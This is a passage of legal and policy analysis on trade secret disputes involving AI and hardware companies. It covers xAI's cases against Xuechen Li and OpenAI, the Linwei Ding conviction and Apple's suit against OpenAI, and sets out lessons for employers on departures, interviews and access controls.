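Even when the secret is clearly defined, the old employer has to show that the new company disclosed, acquired or used it. In older industries, the product itself sometimes contains the evidence. Beck Reed Riden cites a case in which Autodesk, a maker of design software, alleged that a competitor's program had the same peculiar bugs as its own, which was hard to explain without copying. A trained model provides less evidence, because its weights result from the data recipe but don't record what was in it, and different recipes can produce models with similar test scores.

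The firm also stresses that AI developers don't fully understand how their own models work, but the old employer doesn't need to know how the rival's model reasons to find out how it was trained. The best evidence of the model's recipe would be in the rival's configuration files, experiment records and internal messages, which could show the proportions of each kind of data without any analysis of the finished model. But the employer normally can't see them until discovery, and to reach discovery it must first allege enough facts to make it plausible that the rival used its secret. The records may also show which proportions the team chose but not who suggested them or why.

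The position is different if someone trains a model on stolen documents. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* describes an experiment in which researchers gave several large models further training on a harmless writing task. The models then reproduced as much as 85–90% of some copyrighted books from their earlier training. A confidential document could conceivably leave a similar trace, but a recipe that only guided the training would not leave its text in the model.

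Without such a trace, employers rely on circumstantial evidence, as in *WeRide v. Huang* (2019). WeRide, a self-driving car company, accused its former chief executive and former head of hardware technology of taking code to a competitor, AllRide. Its expert testified that AllRide could not have developed the driving abilities it demonstrated within ten weeks of the hardware chief's last day. AllRide also placed its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did, although most competitors put it elsewhere. A federal judge in California found this evidence strong enough for a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues.

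An AI company could make a similar argument if a new competitor suddenly matched a capability that the company had taken years to develop. The inference would be weaker against an established developer, which has its own researchers, large computing resources and a stream of new models. A sudden improvement there might come from the recruit's secrets, the recruit's skill or work that began before they arrived. The new employer can protect itself by keeping dated experiment records and telling recruits in writing not to bring confidential information.

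### How long a secret lasts

A trade secret has no fixed term. Protection can last for decades if nobody else discovers the information, but it ends when the information becomes generally known, whoever publishes it. Competitors may discover it independently or work it out from a product they obtained lawfully (reverse engineering). In AI, where university researchers and developers of open models publish often, a technique can lose protection soon after a researcher leaves. A paper that gives only the general idea may leave the exact settings secret.

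A technique can remain a trade secret after one competitor rediscovers it, provided the competitor also keeps it quiet. The old employer could still sue a former employee who passed it to someone else. There is little direct evidence of how quickly AI companies rediscover each other's methods, so claims that every secret lasts only a few months are guesses. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend observed in 2025 that no court had found that generative AI had destroyed a trade secret by reconstructing it, although some commentators have predicted that this will happen.

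It is also unclear whether developers can lawfully learn a competitor's methods through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Distillation resembles reverse engineering when the competitor sells access to its model. But the leading developers' terms of service forbid using outputs to build competing models, and a federal appeals court ruled in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) that using a bot to collect public data on a huge scale can be improper. The bot in that case gathered more than 43 million insurance quotes in four days. Beck Reed Riden gives the example of an engineer who joins a rival and knows which questions best draw out a third company's model. The engineer's method of questioning could be the old employer's trade secret, even if each question is permissible.

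Courts can be too slow to protect short-lived secrets. A judge can issue an injunction within weeks if the evidence is strong, and damages can cover misuse before the secret became public. But five years after Quintara sued, the appeals court sent its case back with most of the alleged secrets still undecided.

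## xAI's suits against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models, went to court over people who had left for OpenAI. It sued one of them, the engineer Xuechen Li, on 28 August and obtained a court order against him within five days. Four weeks later it sued OpenAI, and it lost that case in June 2026 before discovery began.

### The allegations against Li

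xAI's *Complaint* (2025) gives only the company's side. Li joined in February 2024 as one of about 20 engineers in its initial group, and completed a doctorate in computer science at Stanford the same year. He helped develop and train Grok, with access to components across all of xAI's technology. Such wide access is natural in a team of twenty, but it meant that one person could reach most of what a competitor would want.

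In the summer of 2025, xAI arranged for Li to sell some of his shares to buyers for more than $4.7 million and then, at his request, another $2.2 million worth. It says it agreed to the second sale because it valued his work and wanted to keep him. The money from that sale arrived on 25 July. xAI alleges that on the same day Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled, after renaming and compressing them, and deleted his browser history and system logs.

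Li resigned on 28 July, having already accepted a job at OpenAI that would begin on 19 August. On 1 August, his last day, he signed a certificate stating that he had searched for any xAI documents and returned them. xAI discovered the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from software meant to detect and prevent such transfers. This was 17 days after the alleged copying and ten days after Li left.

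According to xAI, Li met its representatives on 14 and 15 August with his criminal defence lawyer present. xAI says he admitted taking the files and hiding what he had done, both in the meetings and in a handwritten statement. The statement would be strong evidence, but xAI's complaint only paraphrases it. On 18 August Li agreed to let investigators copy his devices and accounts. xAI says he did not provide the password to the most important account, which he had changed a week earlier after receiving its demand letter. His lawyer replied that Li did not remember it. xAI then sued for breach of contract, trade secret misappropriation, violation of California's computer access law and fraud.

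### The restraining order

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that lasts until the court can hold a fuller hearing. *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) gave Li three business days to surrender his personal devices and online accounts for up to two weeks, so that specialists could find and delete xAI's information. It also required him to list every place he had stored that information and answer questions under oath.

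The order also barred Li from doing any work on generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor, or even discussing the subject with their staff, until xAI confirmed that it had deleted all the files. For an AI researcher this came close to a noncompete, but Judge Lin had evidence of copying, which federal law requires before a judge can put conditions on someone's new job. The restriction would also end once the files were gone, whatever Li still remembered. A separate clause forbade him to use any confidential information, which xAI's contract defines to include know-how, but nobody could check his memory for it as they could check a laptop.

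Li's lawyer conceded early in the hearing that Lin would issue some kind of order. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that he was concerned about a possible criminal case. If Li had to list his accounts and hand over passwords, he might incriminate himself, which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to do. Lin gave Li until the next day to say which parts of the order he would refuse to follow on that ground.

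The order was due to expire on 7 October 2025 unless Lin or the parties extended it. OpenAI withdrew its job offer, so Li never worked there. In litigation separate from the OpenAI case, he later invoked the Fifth Amendment when asked whether he had shared xAI's secrets with OpenAI. None of these steps settles whether he is liable, because a restraining order is based on a brief review of incomplete evidence and a refusal to answer is not an admission.

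### Eight departures as a campaign

xAI's second suit, filed on 24 September 2025, concerned at least eight employees whom OpenAI had hired. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025) describes the central claim: the "hiring spree" was a way of getting at xAI's proprietary information, and OpenAI had used generous pay to entice Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, to steal source code. xAI also accused former staff of going after its plans and its methods for running data centres. OpenAI (2025) answered that the suit was a new chapter in a series of meritless cases from Musk.

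The eight people allegedly did very different things. Lin discussed each of them separately in the provisional views she sent to both sides before a hearing, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026). Some further details come from Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026).

| Who | What xAI alleged | Lin's difficulty with it |
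|---|---|---|
| Li | Uploaded source code while OpenAI was recruiting him, and described secret methods in an interview | He never worked at OpenAI, and nothing indicated that OpenAI encouraged the copying |
| Fraiture | Sent source code to his own device the day after accepting OpenAI's offer, and took a video of Musk discussing company plans | No sign that he used either at OpenAI |
| Two employees | Kept work chats on personal devices and shared them with an unidentified third party | The chats may not have held trade secrets, and sharing them was not part of a job at OpenAI |
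| One employee | Tried to open an internal document on data-centre optimisation after starting at OpenAI | The attempt failed |
| A finance executive | Reacted with hostility when xAI asked for an exit certification | People can be hostile to a former employer for many reasons |
| Two employees | Nothing specific | No conduct to assess |

An employer can be liable for a stolen secret if it misappropriates the secret, which includes inducing someone else to steal it, or if its employees misappropriate the secret as part of their jobs. On 24 February 2026 Lin found that xAI had alleged neither. Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026) quotes her main reason: "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself". She thought xAI might have claims against a couple of the former employees, but xAI had not sued them in this case.

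Fraiture's case was the hardest of the eight for OpenAI to answer because he did go to work there, presumably in a similar role. Lin still would not infer that he had used the code. She reasoned that if taking files and then starting a similar job were enough, a company could face a lawsuit whenever it unknowingly hired someone who had done this. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) quotes her as saying that such a rule would undercut the principle that merely possessing a secret is not misappropriation.

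Her concern is reasonable. An honest company can't search the personal devices of everyone it interviews. If it were liable for files it didn't know about, its safest course would be to stop hiring from competitors. Workers in California would then face something like a noncompete without having signed one.

### xAI's best argument

xAI's lawyers urged Lin to consider the facts together, according to Law360's *X.AI Corp. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* (2026). Two engineers had copied source code at about the same time. Both were in touch with the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, while they were considering the move. At around the time of one of Li's downloads, the recruiter sent him a cheerful "nw!", apparently short for "no worries", in reply to a message whose contents xAI did not know. The company added that it could hardly have proof of encouragement before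 discovery, since any proof would be in OpenAI's own records.

This argument is serious because a company that wanted a rival's code would be foolish to ask for it in public. If xAI must state a claim before it can get the OpenAI records it needs to support that claim, a company that steals code carefully is nearly immune from suit.

Lin acknowledged the pattern but thought it insufficient. Innocent recruiting would produce much the same pattern. People who take files when they leave tend to do it while negotiating a new job, so the copying would coincide with a recruiter's messages whether or not the recruiter had asked for anything. A company may well assign one recruiter to several candidates from the same employer. The number eight is also weaker evidence than it seems, because xAI accused only two of the eight of taking source code.

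xAI then asked for a six-month pause so that it could gather evidence through other litigation. Lin refused in March, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports, because a plaintiff should investigate before it sues. Letting a thin case continue also has a cost for workers. A suit that forces eight people's new employer to search its files can frighten the next person who is thinking of leaving, even if it fails.

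After the refusal, companies in xAI's position must rely on what they can observe from outside. Tishler's *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026) lists facts that might have saved the complaint, such as a recruiter's instruction to bring confidential material, a job offer conditional on delivering it, or signs of xAI's methods in OpenAI's products. Beck Reed Riden, the firm where she is a partner, adds that a defendant's later patent filings can reveal misappropriation, as one plaintiff argued in *3D Systems v. Wynne* (2022). Patent filings are less useful as evidence against AI developers that prefer secrecy to patents.

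### The interview presentation

xAI filed its final version of the complaint in March 2026. It dropped a claim under California's unfair competition law and relied mainly on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin went through it in US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, dated 15 June.

Li had been a senior engineer on Grok 4's post-training, the work done on a model after its main training. He specialised in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by earning rewards for good answers. xAI alleged that OpenAI pursued him because it was behind in these areas. OpenAI usually asks candidates to present a past project, and engineers usually cover technical aspects. Members of OpenAI's post-training and reinforcement learning teams interviewed Li. According to xAI, his slides described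 its training recipes, which of them had worked best, and problems it had found in training. The first slide carried the words "confidential material".

If those allegations are accurate, the interview could have been more valuable to OpenAI than the files. Source code written for one company's systems may be hard to use in another's, while a specialist can understand a comparison of training recipes in an hour. According to xAI, the slides covered failures as well as successes.

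Lin held that OpenAI had not induced a theft by asking for the presentation. Employers routinely ask candidates about earlier work, and xAI had given no facts suggesting that OpenAI wanted to hear about proprietary methods. An engineer can discuss reinforcement learning without revealing a secret. If asking were enough, any employer that asked candidates about their earlier work would risk a lawsuit.

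xAI also argued that the interviewers must have realised what they were hearing, and that OpenAI's continued interest in Li therefore encouraged him. Lin thought there were too many gaps in this account. xAI had not filed the slides with its complaint or said that Li put them on the screen, so he might have used them as notes and never read the label aloud. If the interviewers did see the word "confidential", they could have taken it to refer to Li's agreement with OpenAI to keep the recruitment private. They might also have thought the information was sensitive without being a trade secret. One of xAI's own engineers had confirmed that the slides contained trade secrets, but someone at another company would not necessarily know that.

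The explanation that Li spoke from notes is quite plausible. It is harder to believe that specialists in reinforcement learning could watch slides comparing a competitor's unpublished training recipes, if that is what Li showed them, without suspecting that the competitor wanted the recipes kept private. But suspecting that something is private falls short of having reason to know that it is a trade secret. xAI also had the slides and chose not to let Lin see how detailed they were.

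Lin's second reason would have defeated the claim even if the interviewers had known. She read "acquiring" a secret, in federal law, to mean actively obtaining it, so a company that passively hears a secret from a candidate has not acquired it. An interviewer who asks follow-up questions about the exact settings would presumably be in a weaker position, though Lin did not have to decide that.

### What the dismissal decides

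A judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they make a violation plausible. Lin ruled only that these allegations were too weak to justify discovery against OpenAI. She did not find that Li had kept xAI's secrets to himself or that OpenAI had not used them. xAI had no chance to question the interviewers or read OpenAI's messages.

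The dismissal was "with prejudice", according to MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026), so xAI can't rewrite the complaint and try again in Lin's court. OpenAI called the suit baseless and part of a "campaign of harassment" by Musk, who had lost a separate $150 billion case against it four weeks earlier, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). The ruling does not protect the former employees, whom xAI can still sue individually. It also may not cover everything OpenAI does later. The complaint identified which of Li's slides xAI regards as secret, so OpenAI would find it hard to plead ignorance if it used that material now.

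In July 2026 xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Lin's view that passive receipt is not acquisition looks like the easier ground to overturn. She drew on a California court's reading of the state's statute and on a trial court's ruling, while xAI cited a Ninth Circuit decision on Idaho's law that defined acquiring as coming into possession of something. But her finding about what the interviewers knew is an independent ground for dismissal, so xAI has to overturn both.

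### A remedy for files, but not for hiring

Within a week of suing Li, whom it accused of taking files, xAI had an order for the return of its information and a ban on his working for competitors in his field. After nearly nine months, it had still won no remedy against OpenAI, which had hired several of his colleagues.

The restraining order against Li made xAI's case against OpenAI harder to win. When xAI filed the order as an exhibit in that case, Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI* predicted that it would strengthen xAI's argument. Tishler later pointed out that it weakened one claim. Because the order kept Li out of OpenAI, xAI could not argue that he had used its secrets in a job there. She thinks xAI probably needed the order anyway, and that seems right, since few companies would leave their source code with a competitor's new employee to strengthen a lawsuit.

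An AI developer that worries about departures therefore can't count on suing the next employer, and has more to gain from preventing the copying. xAI had a chance to do so, because its monitoring software recorded the transfer on 25 July, before Li resigned, but nobody acted on the record until ten days after he left. xAI also accepted his signed certificate, and its fraud claim says this false assurance led it to let him leave without further investigation. That argument may help xAI in court, but it describes a poor security practice, since xAI took a departing employee's word when its own logs contained evidence against it. xAI did better with the former employee who tried, while at OpenAI, to open the data-centre document and could not.

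The second share sale was partly meant to retain Li, but he resigned three days after the proceeds arrived. A large share sale is a poor warning sign by itself, because many people sell shares and stay. Nathan and colleagues describe a California law that, for contracts signed since 1 January 2026, bans most terms requiring a worker to repay a debt or pay a penalty when the job ends. They suggest that trade secret suits may become more common as employers lose other ways of retaining staff.

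### Keeping a recruit's old secrets out

The new employer is often better placed than the old one to stop a secret from spreading, because it controls the interview, the recruit's laptop and the first assignment. It also has reasons to do so. Although OpenAI won, it spent months in court and lost the engineer it had wanted to hire.

Lin contrasted xAI's case with *Genentech v. JHL Biotech* (2019), which gives some idea of what puts a company on notice. The defendant in that case had allegedly received a technical report with Genentech's name and the words "Confidential" and "Internal Only" on the cover, along with a request not to show it to others. A company that receives something like that can't plausibly say it didn't understand that the material was confidential. Interviewers need to know in advance that if a candidate offers such a document, they should stop the candidate, decline the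 document and tell the company's lawyers, without forwarding it to colleagues to ask whether it is a problem.

It is safer to design the interview so that the problem rarely comes up. The company can state in the written invitation that the candidate must not reveal a current or former employer's confidential information. It can ask for a talk on published work or set a problem of its own, instead of asking about a past project. People from secretive labs may never have published their best results, so an invented problem is often fairer. If the company wants to hear about past projects, a lawyer or recruiter outside the research team could review the slides first. Specialists are the best judges of a specialist, but they could also make the most use of what they hear, so at least one person in the room should be there to interrupt if the candidate starts to reveal something confidential.

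Recruiters should use company accounts that keep a record. Lin found nothing improper in the use of Signal, but a saved conversation would have shown what the recruiter was answering with "nw!" and could have cleared OpenAI of suspicion on that point. Secrecy about the hire can also cause trouble. Li apparently believed that his nondisclosure agreement with OpenAI stopped him from telling xAI where he was going. A hiring company can tell recruits that they may name it once they have accepted, which lets the old employer take precautions and does little harm to the new one.

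After making an offer, the company can require the recruit to return every file and device before the first day and to confirm this in writing. A signed confirmation proves little, as the certificate Li signed for xAI shows, so technical limits are worth adding, such as preventing new staff from connecting personal storage to work computers. If evidence of copying emerges, the company can delay the start date or withdraw the offer, as OpenAI did with Li.

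What recruits remember is harder to keep out. A company can keep someone away from the project closest to their old one for a few months, and can put people who arrive from the same team on different projects so that they don't rebuild their former employer's system from memory. Both measures keep the company from using some of the expertise it hired them for. They also restrict people who have done nothing wrong, and half a year of unfamiliar work in a fast-moving field may seriously set a researcher back. For an ordinary recruit, clear written instructions and a manager who will not ask about the old employer's methods are probably enough. The stricter measures make more sense when the recruit led the competing project or the old employer has already complained.

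## Files and access at departure: Google's Linwei Ding and Apple's suit against OpenAI

xAI found the record of Xuechen Li's alleged copying 17 days after the event. Google took about 19 months to find out what Linwei Ding had been uploading. Ding, a software engineer, began in May 2022 and still worked at Google when it caught him at the end of 2023. Apple, meanwhile, alleges that an engineer named Chang Liu downloaded its files after he had already left for OpenAI. Employers tend to concentrate their checks on the last days of a job, but Ding did most of his copying long before then and Liu allegedly did his afterwards. A jury convicted Ding, while Apple's claims against Liu have not reached trial.

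### A year of uploads and a company on the side

Ding joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he moved more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to a personal cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The documents covered AI chips and the supercomputing systems built around them, not model weights. That averages fewer than 200 pages a month, and if he spread the uploads evenly, software that looks for unusually large transfers might never have flagged them. The IAEA's warning about protracted theft describes the same pattern in nuclear material.

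While employed at Google, Ding was dealing with two Chinese technology companies. He negotiated to become chief technology officer of one, a start-up, and in 2023 he founded the other, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and became its chief executive. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports prosecutors' evidence that he told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. At the end of 2023 he applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai city government, and wrote that he planned to help China achieve internationally competitive computing power.

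Planning a company before resigning is common and often harmless. Ding's venture was a much stronger warning sign than most because its pitch depended on his employer's technology. It was also far easier to discover than the copying, which a person can do alone, because a founder has to tell investors what the company will do and who runs it.

### What alerted Google

According to the indictment that prosecutors filed in March 2024, Google noticed on 2 December 2023 that Ding, then in China, had uploaded more files to a second personal account. He told a company investigator that he wanted them as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted any Google information in his possession. He did not mention the earlier uploads.

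Ding resigned on 26 December. China Money Network reports that he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks earlier, which means he did so after signing the statement.

The second warning came on 29 December, when Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing the month before. Google suspended his access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his network activity history, where it found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. It also checked security camera footage, which showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at a Google building on days when he was in China.

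Google therefore already had a record of the main theft when its investigator spoke to Ding. If Google had searched that record in early December, it would probably have caught him before he resigned and before he moved the files to his own computer. The investigator may have thought the matter was minor. Many people send themselves a few work files for innocent reasons, and a company that searched everyone's history over every small upload would be an unpleasant place to work. But Google had just caught Ding moving confidential files out, and checking whether he had done it before would have been a modest step. Google relied on a signed assurance instead, as xAI later did with Li.

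Ding's badge records might also have exposed him. If network records show an employee connecting from China on a day when their badge opens a door in California, one of the two records is wrong. Companies usually keep door and network records in different systems, so someone has to decide to compare them.

### The conviction, the acquittal and the sentence

A federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 after three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). It found him guilty of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or someone acting for it, and carries up to 15 years in prison per count, compared with 10 for ordinary trade secret theft.

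On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government during the relevant period (Business Today, 2026). Ding's application to the Shanghai talent programme, for example, dates from months after the main uploads ended. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" but upheld all seven trade secret convictions, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Accounts written before August, including the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, are out of date on the espionage convictions.

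If Chhabria's description is accurate, a disorganised thief took material from Google, one of the world's most technically capable companies, for about a year without anyone noticing. That should worry security teams, because a careful thief would presumably have been even harder to detect.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay a little over $189,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today gives it as $25,000. Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

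On 19 October the US government also imposed sanctions on businesses linked to him: Zhisuan; MiraclePlus, a Beijing firm that invests in start-ups and runs programmes for founders; two MiraclePlus funds; and a company that one of the funds owns. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or debt. The government used a January 2023 law that covers foreigners who take part in, or benefit from, significant thefts of American trade secrets. The sanctions give investors abroad a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from. The government couldn't use that law against an American company that hired an American competitor's engineer.

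### Apple's allegations against Chang Liu

Apple's dispute with OpenAI is about consumer hardware, not AI models. The secrets at issue concern things like circuit boards, batteries, metal finishes and suppliers. OpenAI plans to sell its own devices, and in May 2025 it announced it was buying io Products, a hardware start-up co-founded by former Apple executives, for about $6.5 billion. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) notes that the two companies are still partners in building ChatGPT into Apple's products.

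Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026), filed on 10 July, names OpenAI, io and two individuals. One is Liu, an electrical engineer who spent eight years on the iPhone and left on 22 January 2026. Apple says he didn't respond when it tried to arrange an exit interview, have him sign a confidentiality reminder and confirm that he had returned his devices. It says he kept at least one work laptop.

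On about 9 February, 18 days after leaving, Liu allegedly tried to open Apple's network storage and found that he still could. Apple blames an authentication bug that it had not known about. The complaint quotes him calling the discovery "so funny" in a message to Yu-Ting "Alyssa" Peng, a friend still working at Apple. Over the following weeks, Apple says, he downloaded dozens of confidential files while developing hardware for OpenAI. They included a compilation of more than a thousand pages and a presentation on how Apple makes and tests its main circuit boards.

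This is a plain case of residual access with an unusual cause. Apple says that it disables storage access when people leave and that the bug defeated this step. If so, an auditor who checked whether the step was on Apple's exit checklist would have found nothing wrong. Apple needed to test whether the access had ended, for instance by trying to open the storage with a former employee's credentials.

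Apple could also have set an alarm for any activity by a former employee's account. Someone who has left has no legitimate reason to download anything, so a single download would justify alerting the security team, and false alarms should be rare. Apple did have server logs, which it used afterwards to check the few other users affected by the bug. It says none of them appear to have taken anything.

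The missing laptop and unanswered messages were simpler signals, and Apple had both within days. Google locked Ding's laptop remotely once it learned of his pitch in Beijing. An employer could routinely lock any laptop that a departing employee fails to return by a set date, without accusing anyone of theft.

Apple also says that Liu used Peng's work computer and that she kept him informed about active projects and suppliers for months. She joined OpenAI in April. Closing Liu's account would not have stopped any of this, just as removing A. Q. Khan from enrichment work did not stop him from writing to former colleagues. The employer's best protection here is to tell remaining staff clearly what they may still discuss with a friend who has left.

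### Interviews and exit advice

The second individual defendant is Tang Yew Tan, who worked at Apple for 24 years, led product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch, and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Apple alleges that he used its internal code names to ask job candidates about unreleased products, and that he and his team asked candidates to bring "actual parts" to interviews for "show and tell". One candidate was surprised that people could take such things out of the office.

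These allegations go further than xAI's case against OpenAI, in which Judge Rita Lin found nothing about OpenAI's own conduct. Asking someone to bring in a component from their employer's unreleased product is much harder to explain innocently than asking about a past project, though some of the parts may have come from devices already on sale.

Apple further claims that Tan kept or obtained an internal document, marked "Need to Know", that describes Apple's security procedures for departing staff, and that OpenAI shared it with recruits before they resigned. OpenAI allegedly told them not to reveal where they were going, so that Apple would let them work out two weeks' notice instead of escorting them from the building. Some of this is ordinary advice, since workers need not announce their next job and many lawyers would tell them to read anything carefully before signing it at an exit interview.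 But it still exposes a weakness in exit procedures, because every employee who leaves learns what the employer checks and can tell the next one. Employers should therefore rely on checks that work even when departing staff know about them.

Apple has expanded its case several times. In August it said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, and called this "misappropriation at the organizational level", according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. With Liu and Tan, that makes at least 13 people, or about 3% of the former Apple staff at OpenAI, so even by its own account in August, Apple had not identified wrongdoing by the great majority. On 31 August Apple added a claim that a laptop proved a former employee had used Apple's files in his work for OpenAI, according to Washenko (2026), *Apple adds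 more allegations to its trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI*.

The largest addition came on 30 November, when Apple asked permission to file a new complaint. It had given OpenAI a list of 104 allegedly stolen secrets in August and now listed at least 481, a figure also reported in *Apple claims in court filing that OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets* (Dent, 2026). Apple now also alleges that Tan copied his entire work MacBook before he moved, according to *Apple Now Accuses OpenAI of Taking 481 Trade Secrets, Up From 104* (Faisal, 2026). The court had not decided whether to allow the new complaint, and Apple still has to prove that anything on the longer list qualifies for protection. The number of secrets is a poor measure of harm because a plaintiff can divide a single document into many secrets.

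### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI denies the allegations and says it neither has nor wants Apple's secrets. In a court filing, it accused Apple of portraying "ordinary job interviews" as theft to discourage people from leaving. It also says Tan has always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information.

Its most specific answer concerns Liu. OpenAI's *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), posted on 3 August, reproduces messages in which Apple employees asked him for help after he had left. On Liu's last day and the next, a colleague was still struggling to copy Liu's work files. The colleague put off pressing a button that seems to have recorded Liu's departure in Apple's personnel system. Liu's iCloud account stayed connected to a laptop at Apple until the end of January so that the copying could continue. In February and March the same colleague sent him technical questions.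 Liu answered one in March by saying which folder to look in and whom to contact. Someone else on the thread then called the exchange "highly irregular" and asked to leave it.

The messages weaken Apple's portrayal of itself as careful and of Liu as furtive. They show Apple staff treating him as a colleague for weeks after he had joined a competitor, and they provide an innocent explanation for some of his later contact with Apple's information. But they don't explain everything Apple alleges. In the messages OpenAI published, nobody asks Liu to download dozens of files, and he could have answered the questions from memory. The messages also don't cover what he allegedly said to Peng.

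OpenAI also argues that residual access is common at Apple because the company fails to manage people's access properly when they leave. It says former employees can therefore still have access to files they don't want or even know about. Apple describes a rare bug that affected few people. Apple's own logs should show which version is right, which matters legally because Apple must show that it took reasonable steps to protect its secrets. A single bug it didn't know about is unlikely to defeat its case on that point, but years of leaving accounts open might. Even then, former employees would not have permission to use an account just because it still worked.

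The companies also disagree about whether Apple gave any warning. Apple says in its complaint that it wrote to OpenAI in February and never got a response. The emails that OpenAI published show a more confused exchange. On 23 February Apple's outside lawyer wrote to OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, under a subject line about former employees keeping confidential information. Minutes later he wrote again to thank Chang for a phone call, but the call had been with a Mr Wang, one of the former employees concerned. Chang told Apple's in-house lawyers that the outside lawyer was lying about having spoken to him, and asked whether he really represented Apple. They confirmed that he did and referred to a miscommunication. OpenAI says that it heard nothing more for five months and that Apple never raised the specific claims now in the lawsuit.

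Apple was therefore wrong to say that OpenAI never responded, but OpenAI knew that Apple was worried about people keeping its information. Liu's alleged downloads began about two weeks before the first email and went on for several weeks, so they may well have continued while the lawyers argued over a phone call. A competent exchange at that point could have led either company to check his account.

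### OpenAI's allegation against a returning employee

On 14 October, hours before an important hearing, OpenAI made a similar accusation about a man who had joined it from Apple, stayed for six months and then returned to Apple. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Employee Sent Over 100 Confidential Files* (2026) describes the filing, in which OpenAI said he had sent more than a hundred highly confidential files to personal accounts, some of them just after midnight in Singapore on 2 June, his last day. The files allegedly included detailed images of an unreleased device, engineering and manufacturing data, and supplier information. OpenAI also said it understood that he had presented its product plans to senior Apple executives.

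Apple replied the same day. It said that OpenAI had first raised the matter on the afternoon of Friday 9 October and that Apple had begun to investigate that afternoon. Apple said that by Monday it had found no confidential OpenAI information, and that it asked for more detail so that it could search again, but OpenAI went to court instead of answering. Apple added that its policies forbid new staff from using a former employer's secrets, that the matter was unrelated to its own lawsuit, and that OpenAI was trying to distract attention from the evidence. A search over one weekend can't rule much out, especially if the files went to personal accounts that Apple doesn't control, but OpenAI has not proved its claim either.

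If the claim is true, it reflects badly on OpenAI's own controls. An exit check should look for transfers to personal accounts on an employee's last day, but OpenAI says it found these only about four months later, through forensic work for the Apple lawsuit. Faisal reports that OpenAI filed a countersuit in late November accusing Apple of stealing its hardware secrets.

### The rulings so far

Judge Edward Davila, who is hearing the case in San Jose, has mostly ruled on what evidence the two sides must exchange. On 13 October he ordered OpenAI and the other defendants to hand over some material early, including copies they had already made of devices for the lawsuit, the guides OpenAI used to interview Apple candidates for hardware jobs, and Liu and Peng's conversations on the messaging app LINE. Apple may also question Liu, Tan and Peng under oath. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond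 to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) reports that Davila refused Apple early access to all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries. OpenAI had complained that Apple wanted to rummage through a competitor's files. Davila thought the complaint "not entirely frivolous", but noted that Apple had already provided a preliminary list of its secrets.

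According to the order, Apple's expert concluded that Liu used one of Apple's secret files in March 2026, after he had joined OpenAI. The defendants' expert reported no evidence that Liu had used such a file with any AI platform, which does not rule out other uses. Davila did not decide which expert was right, but he accepted that logs and similar traces could disappear if Apple had to wait.

At the hearing on 14 October, Davila said he was "highly likely" to bar former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). He was less receptive to Apple's request to inspect every device and repository that contained its secrets, which he called a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer replied that the company would limit the inspections to a few people.

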